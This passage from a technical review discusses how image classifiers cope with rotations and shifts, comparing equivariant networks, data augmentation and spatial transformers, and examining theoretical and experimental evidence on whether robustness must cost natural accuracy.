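More recent work on other kinds of network has not settled the question. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, studied Mamba networks, which process an image as a sequence of small patches and carry information from one patch to the next. Rotating the image changes the order of the patches and therefore the output. Their equivariant version scans the image along four paths that are rotations of one another, so its output stays the same when the image turns by 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

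On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and about 130,000 training images, an ordinary Mamba network trained without rotated images scored 87.96% on upright images and between 74.86% and 76.84% on rotated ones. Training with random rotations over the full circle raised its accuracy on rotated images to about 85% but lowered it on upright ones to 86.50%. The equivariant network, trained with the same augmentation, scored 88.48% in all four orientations and had about a third as many parameters.

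In Zhao and colleagues' test, built-in symmetry clearly beat augmentation, on larger and more varied images than those used in 2019. But the test used exactly the rotations for which the network is symmetric by design, whereas the 2019 test of G-ResNet44 used none of them. Zhao and colleagues did not try an invariance penalty or search for worst-case transformations, so their result shows only the limits of plain augmentation.

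Their other experiments suggest that the equivariant design helps beyond making the output invariant. An ordinary Mamba network also becomes invariant to quarter turns if it classifies an image in all four orientations and averages the results. With the same amount of computation, this version reached 84.50%, compared with 88.58% for the equivariant one. The advantage also depended on the data. On pixel labeling, the larger equivariant network gained 3 to 6 points on aerial and medical images, which have no natural "up", but lost almost 2 points on ADE20K, a dataset of everyday scenes.

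Symmetry may also help against pixel perturbations. In *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) reported that adding rotation- and scale-equivariant layers made networks more robust to these perturbations on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. This result does not bear directly on spatial robustness, and by their own theory such networks remain sensitive to changes that are not rotations or rescalings, including most pixel perturbations.

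Augmentation remains a strong alternative to spatial transformers. In *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers*, Schmidt, Siegl and colleagues (2025) adapted spatial transformers to vision transformers, a type of image network, and tested them on photographs of moths that had been rotated, shrunk and sheared. A standard classifier scored 90.2% on a European collection and 61.7% on an Ecuadorian one. Augmentation alone raised these scores to 95.1% and 70.7%. The original spatial transformer, also trained on augmented images, reached 94.6% and 65.4%. Only the team's own method beat augmentation on both collections, with 96.5% and 72.5% in one version. These are again average accuracies, and no network had an invariance penalty.

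Schmidt and colleagues also showed that correcting a picture can work without knowledge of the true rotation. On handwritten digits, they kept a classifier fixed and trained only the part that turns the picture upright. Accuracy on rotated digits rose from 52.95% to 96.10%. A digit on a plain background loses little when a program rotates it twice, which may be why the correction succeeded here but failed on the photographs used in 2019.

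## Whether robustness to rotations and shifts must cost accuracy

A network that is robust to rotations may misclassify more unmodified images than a standard network does, so robust accuracy alone does not show whether a penalty is worth using. For pixel perturbations, several groups have constructed problems in which robustness necessarily lowers accuracy on unmodified images, even when the true data distribution is known.

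### Problems in which robustness must cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built a classification problem with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. It also has d weak features, each of which follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has the correct sign 99.9% of the time.

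An attacker who may change every feature by 2η, here 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly like those of an input with the opposite label. Under this attack, a classifier that averages the weak features is right about 0.1% of the time. Such a small change barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

No other classifier can avoid the problem. Suppose one has 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs. It misclassifies 1% of all inputs, and so at most a fifth of the 5% whose strong feature is wrong. When the strong and weak features disagree, it therefore follows the weak ones at least 80% of the time. The attack creates this disagreement in the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right, so the classifier gets at most 20% of those right. The other inputs add nothing to this maximum, because after the attack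 all their features point to the wrong label. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.2 × 95%, or 19%. In general, an accuracy of 1 − δ on unaltered inputs limits robust accuracy to δp/(1 − p). The argument does not depend on a training sample, so more data cannot raise this limit.

Zhang and colleagues gave a simpler example. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate between strips of width ε. The best ordinary classifier makes no errors on unchanged inputs, but a change of ε can move any point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. The example is an illustration, not a general theorem; the paper's theorems bound how far the robust error can exceed the lowest possible natural error.

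The trade-off also occurs in less contrived settings. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) studied classes that follow normal distributions with equal spread. For two classes and an attacker whose changes to the input are limited in ℓ2 distance, they found no trade-off if the classes are equally common. If one is more common, no classifier minimizes both the ordinary error and the error under attack, regardless of the training method or amount of data.

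A one-dimensional example shows why. Let the classes have means −m and m and variance 1, and let q be the share of the negative class. The best threshold between them is ln(q/(1 − q))/(2m). An attacker who can move inputs by ε effectively reduces m to m − ε. When q = ½, the best threshold is zero with or without the attacker. When q = 0.8, m = 1 and ε = 0.5, the best threshold rises from 0.69 to 1.39 and the natural error from 11.2% to 13.7%.

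In all three constructions, a permitted change to the input can alter how likely each label is. Theorem 2 of the 2019 paper excludes this.

### The premises of Theorem 2

The first part of Yang and colleagues' theorem rests on four premises:

- Each image belongs to exactly one transformation set.
- The network can represent every invariant classifier.
- Within a set, the label does not depend on which version of the image one sees. In symbols, Y ⊥ X | G^X.
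- The losses are averages over the true distribution, which amounts to having infinite data.

Under these premises, every classifier that minimizes the robust loss also minimizes the natural loss. By the third premise, the label frequencies are the same for all images in a set, so the same prediction is best for all of them. Let f* be the classifier that makes this best prediction on every set. It is invariant, so the network can represent it, and its natural loss is the lowest possible. Now take any f that minimizes the robust loss. Because the search for the worst copy includes the original image, the robust loss of f is at least its natural loss, and

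L_nat(f) ≤ L_rob(f) ≤ L_rob(f*) = L_nat(f*).

Since no classifier has a lower natural loss than f*, f must match it.

The second part is a converse stating that every minimizer of the natural loss is invariant. It needs two more conditions. First, every version in a transformation set must occur in the data. If all photographs were upright, the natural loss would not depend on the predictions for tilted ones, and a fragile classifier could minimize it. Second, the loss must be injective, meaning that it gives different predictions different values. A loss that only counts errors is not injective, because it treats a 60% and a 90% probability for the correct label the same.

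Yang and colleagues define a transformation set to contain only images that occur, so the first condition holds almost by definition. In practice, though, most CIFAR-10 objects are upright, so their sets are probably much narrower than the 30 degrees in each direction that the experiments test.

The second premise is hard to check directly, but there is some evidence for it. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) report that a network trained against pixel perturbations reached 100% natural and robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but only 87.3% natural and 45.8% robust accuracy on the test images. A network too simple to be both accurate and robust would have failed on the training images too. This does not prove that the network can represent every invariant classifier, but it suggests that the main difficulty is not that the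 network is too simple.

### When the angle carries information

The third premise fails if a picture's angle is a clue to its label. The earlier two-image example satisfied it because both images had an 80% chance of label 1. If the chances are instead 95% for one image and 65% for the other, the robust loss still depends only on their average. The robust optimum therefore still predicts 0.8 for both, with a natural loss of 0.500. Predicting 0.95 and 0.65 would lower the natural loss to 0.423, and the robust optimum stays above that however much data is available.

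In this case invariance increases the loss but doesn't reduce accuracy, since both classifiers choose label 1 for both images and are right 80% of the time. Accuracy falls only if the more likely label differs between images in the set. If the chances of label 1 are 95% and 35%, the best natural classifier is again right 80% of the time, but an invariant one is right at most 65% of the time.

Yang and colleagues argue that SVHN satisfies the premise because a house number keeps its label when it rotates by at most 30 degrees. The theorem requires slightly more than this. A blurred digit might be a 1 or a 7, and its slant could make one of them more likely even though rotating it never changes the true label. In CIFAR-10, a grey shape at a steep angle is perhaps more often an aircraft than a ship. Such clues matter mainly for ambiguous pictures, so ignoring them probably reduces accuracy only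 slightly, but nobody in this literature has measured the effect.

### When the search reaches another set

The first premise, that sets do not overlap, depends on the idealization that each digital image corresponds to exactly one continuous picture. Yang and colleagues say this assumption typically holds in practice, but elsewhere in the same paper they note that the correspondence is generally not one-to-one, which is why their program has to blend neighbouring pixels.

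More concretely, a wide search can give images the wrong label. Suppose sixes lean by up to 50 degrees either way. The search must then extend 100 degrees, the full width of the set, in both directions, so from a six that already leans 50 degrees it reaches 150. A nine that leans 30 degrees looks the same as a six turned by 150, so the search ranges overlap even though the true sets do not, and the model would be trained to label a nine as "6".

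The paper's answer is that the wide search minimizes an upper bound on the robust loss. The theorem still holds for the true sets, but a classifier that minimizes the bound need not minimize the robust loss. This need not affect natural accuracy if the pictures the search finds outside the set never occur, because a sufficiently flexible classifier can give them any label. For sixes and nines, the search first reaches the other digit when the sets extend 45 degrees each way. The experiments use a search of 30 degrees, which corresponds to sets of only 15 degrees each way, so the problem does not arise there.

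### Natural accuracy in the experiments

The table gives natural accuracy for the same training runs whose robust accuracy appeared earlier. The mixed-batch result comes from the first version of the paper. Mixed-batch training computes the loss on both the unaltered images and their worst copies. All networks except G-ResNet44 are ResNet-32s.

| Training | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.48% | 92.11% |
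| Random augmentation | 93.97% | 89.93% |
| Random copies with ℓ2 penalty, natural loss | 96.34% | 87.80% |
| Adversarial training, worst-of-10 | 96.03% | 91.78% |
| Worst-of-10 with KL penalty | 96.13% | 90.31% |
| Worst-of-10 with ℓ2 penalty | 96.53% | 90.53% |
| Adversarial training, mixed batches | 96.56% | 93.44% |
| G-ResNet44, random rotations | 95.05% | 93.08% |

On SVHN, the ℓ2 penalty with worst-of-10 lowers the natural error by almost a quarter, from 4.52% to 3.47%. Adversarial training on mixed batches does equally well without a penalty. The penalty makes a larger difference with random copies, where plain augmentation lowers natural accuracy by 1.5 points compared with standard training and the penalized version raises it by 0.9.

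Yang and colleagues present the SVHN results as confirmation of Theorem 2 and write that natural accuracy "even increases under mild assumptions". The theorem does not imply an increase, because with infinite data standard training would also reach the lowest natural loss, and robust training could at best equal it. The gain on SVHN must therefore come from something the theorem leaves out. This is most likely the finite size of the training set, since adding tilted copies of its digits makes up for tilted digits it lacks.

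On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy falls by 1.6 points with the ℓ2 penalty and worst-of-10, and by 4.3 points with the ℓ2 penalty on random copies. The network trained with the penalty on random copies matches the specialized G-ResNet44 in robust accuracy, at about 71.6%, but its natural accuracy is more than five points lower. Part of the drop in natural accuracy may come from the choice of λ, because natural accuracy declines as λ grows and the team tuned λ for robust accuracy alone.

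Natural accuracy does not have to fall on this dataset. Adversarial training on mixed batches raised it to 93.44%, above the standard network, but robust accuracy was 68.14%, compared with 71.17% for training on worst copies alone. On CIFAR-100, mixed batches raised natural accuracy from 70.23% to 73.03%.

The fall does not refute Theorem 2 either, because the theorem compares the best possible classifiers under the true distribution, while a real network learns from 50,000 photographs and its training may stop far from the optimum. This also limits the theorem's practical use. It gives no estimate of how much data is enough, so it does not guarantee that a robust network will keep its natural accuracy on a particular dataset.

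### How correct extra data can raise the error

Yang also co-authored two papers on what happens when training data is finite. The 2019 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues uses the example of a staircase function. The inputs lie at whole numbers or, rarely, slightly to one side, and the target is the nearest whole number plus noise. With few samples, ordinary training finds a straight line, which is almost right everywhere. Robust training must fit a function that is flat around each training point, and the resulting staircase is badly wrong at steps with no training points. In the paper's simulations, robust training did worse than ordinary training with 40 samples and slightly better with 25,000.

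In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues identified the cause of the tradeoff in linear regression without noise. In their smallest example, the target is a weighted sum of three input coordinates with true weights (1, 0, 1), and the only training point is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. Many weight vectors fit this point. The method picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, (0, 0, 1), so its first weight is off by 1.

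We now add the point (1, 1, 0), whose correct target is also 1. We can think of it as a transformed copy with the same label. The first two weights must now sum to 1, and the shortest solution splits the sum evenly, giving (½, ½, 1). The first weight is closer to the truth, but the second, which had been exactly right, is now off by ½.

A mistake in a weight matters more when its coordinate varies more in new data. If the first two coordinates are uncorrelated with mean zero and variances of 1 and 10, the expected squared error is 1 × 1² + 10 × 0² = 1 before the new point and 1 × (½)² + 10 × (½)² = 2.75 after it, so adding a correct data point almost triples the error. If both variances were 1, the error would fall to 0.5. The error rises because the method favors short weight vectors, which treats all coordinates alike even though they vary by different amounts. A further point that determined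 the remaining weight would bring the error to zero, so the increase disappears with enough data.

Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the cost can vary between kinds of perturbation:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, spatial test | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Worst-of-10 rotations and shifts | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| The same with unlabeled images | 95.8% | 75.1% |
| Standard, pixel test | 95.2% | 0.8% |
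| Adversarial training on pixels | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| The same with unlabeled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Spatial training does not reduce natural accuracy here, whereas it did in most of the 2019 runs on CIFAR-10. The reason for the difference is uncertain, because the network is larger and the training objective probably gave equal weight to unaltered images and transformed copies, as mixed batches do.

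The rows with unlabeled images use robust self-training, a method that several groups introduced in 2019 to improve robustness. A standard network first labels 500,000 extra images, and a second network then trains robustly on these and the original data. The extra images keep the second network's predictions close to the standard network's on common kinds of input. In the three-coordinate example, the method would consider only weights that fit both points and choose those whose predictions on typical inputs differ least from the standard solution's. These weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), with an error of 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression, with the input distribution known, the method never has a higher natural error than standard training.

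The remedy is only partial for neural networks. Non-robust self-training on the same unlabeled images reached 96.4% natural accuracy, 4.6 points higher than robust training against pixel perturbations.

Researchers also disagree about how the drop in accuracy changes with the amount of data. Raghunathan and colleagues found in both papers that it shrinks on CIFAR-10 as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training helped when data were scarce, particularly on MNIST, and that the drop appeared as data increased. In their 2019 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues found no drop on MNIST and attributed the earlier result to poor initial weights, from which adversarial training had not converged. The two patterns on CIFAR-10 may be parts of one curve. The 2020 paper describes theoretical work by Min, Chen and Karbasi in which, for a weak attacker, the drop first grows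 with the amount of data and later vanishes.

### Whether spatial changes are fundamentally different

Yang and colleagues wrote that the trade-off is "fundamentally different for spatial transformations due to their group structure". The work on finite data weakens this claim. In an appendix to their 2019 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that there is no trade-off in the infinite-data limit for any perturbation that preserves the label. For classification, only the most likely label has to stay the same. The proof is nearly the same as the proof of Theorem 2 above, and it doesn't require a group or separate sets. Yang and colleagues cite that paper, along with Tsipras and Zhang, as showing a fundamental trade-off for pixel perturbations, although the trade-off in its staircase example disappears with unlimited data.

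Label preservation is still easier to satisfy when the sets don't overlap. The ranges of pixel perturbations around neighbouring images do overlap, so requiring equal outputs within each range can force equal outputs along a chain of images. In Zhang and colleagues' strips, the chain covers the whole line, so only a constant classifier is robust. On real images, the chain stops if the gaps between classes are wide enough.

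The answer depends on whether such gaps exist. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that people do not notice these perturbations and label images correctly with or without them, so an accurate and robust classifier exists. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, perhaps because they use faint patterns that people ignore and an attacker can erase. If that is right, removing those patterns lowers accuracy even with unlimited data.

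The remaining difference between spatial and pixel changes is therefore one of degree. A rotation with a shift has three parameters and usually leaves the label clear, and training against it reduced accuracy little, if at all, in the 2020 experiments. Training against pixel changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range reduced accuracy by eight points. At 1/255, the drop was only half a point, from 94.63% to 94.15%, on a smaller network, so the size of the perturbation matters as well as its kind.

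### Robustness to pixels against robustness to rotations

A network may also have to give up one kind of robustness to gain another. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks against increasingly strong pixel attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256. As pixel robustness grew, the networks' accuracy under rotations, shifts and related transformations of the whole image tended to fall, though unevenly. Their accuracy under flow-based attacks, which move individual pixels by small amounts, rose steadily.

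Sun and colleagues attribute this to which pixels the networks rely on. Their maps of influential pixels show that networks trained on pixel perturbations depend on a sparse outline of the object, while networks trained on rotations and shifts use many pixels across the image. Small local distortions leave the outline mostly intact, but rotating the whole image moves it.

Their evidence for the conflict has a weakness, because they used gradients to search for the worst rotation, and this method missed most harmful rotations in earlier experiments by Engstrom and colleagues. When Engstrom and colleagues used a grid search, they found that pixel training reduced spatial robustness on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.
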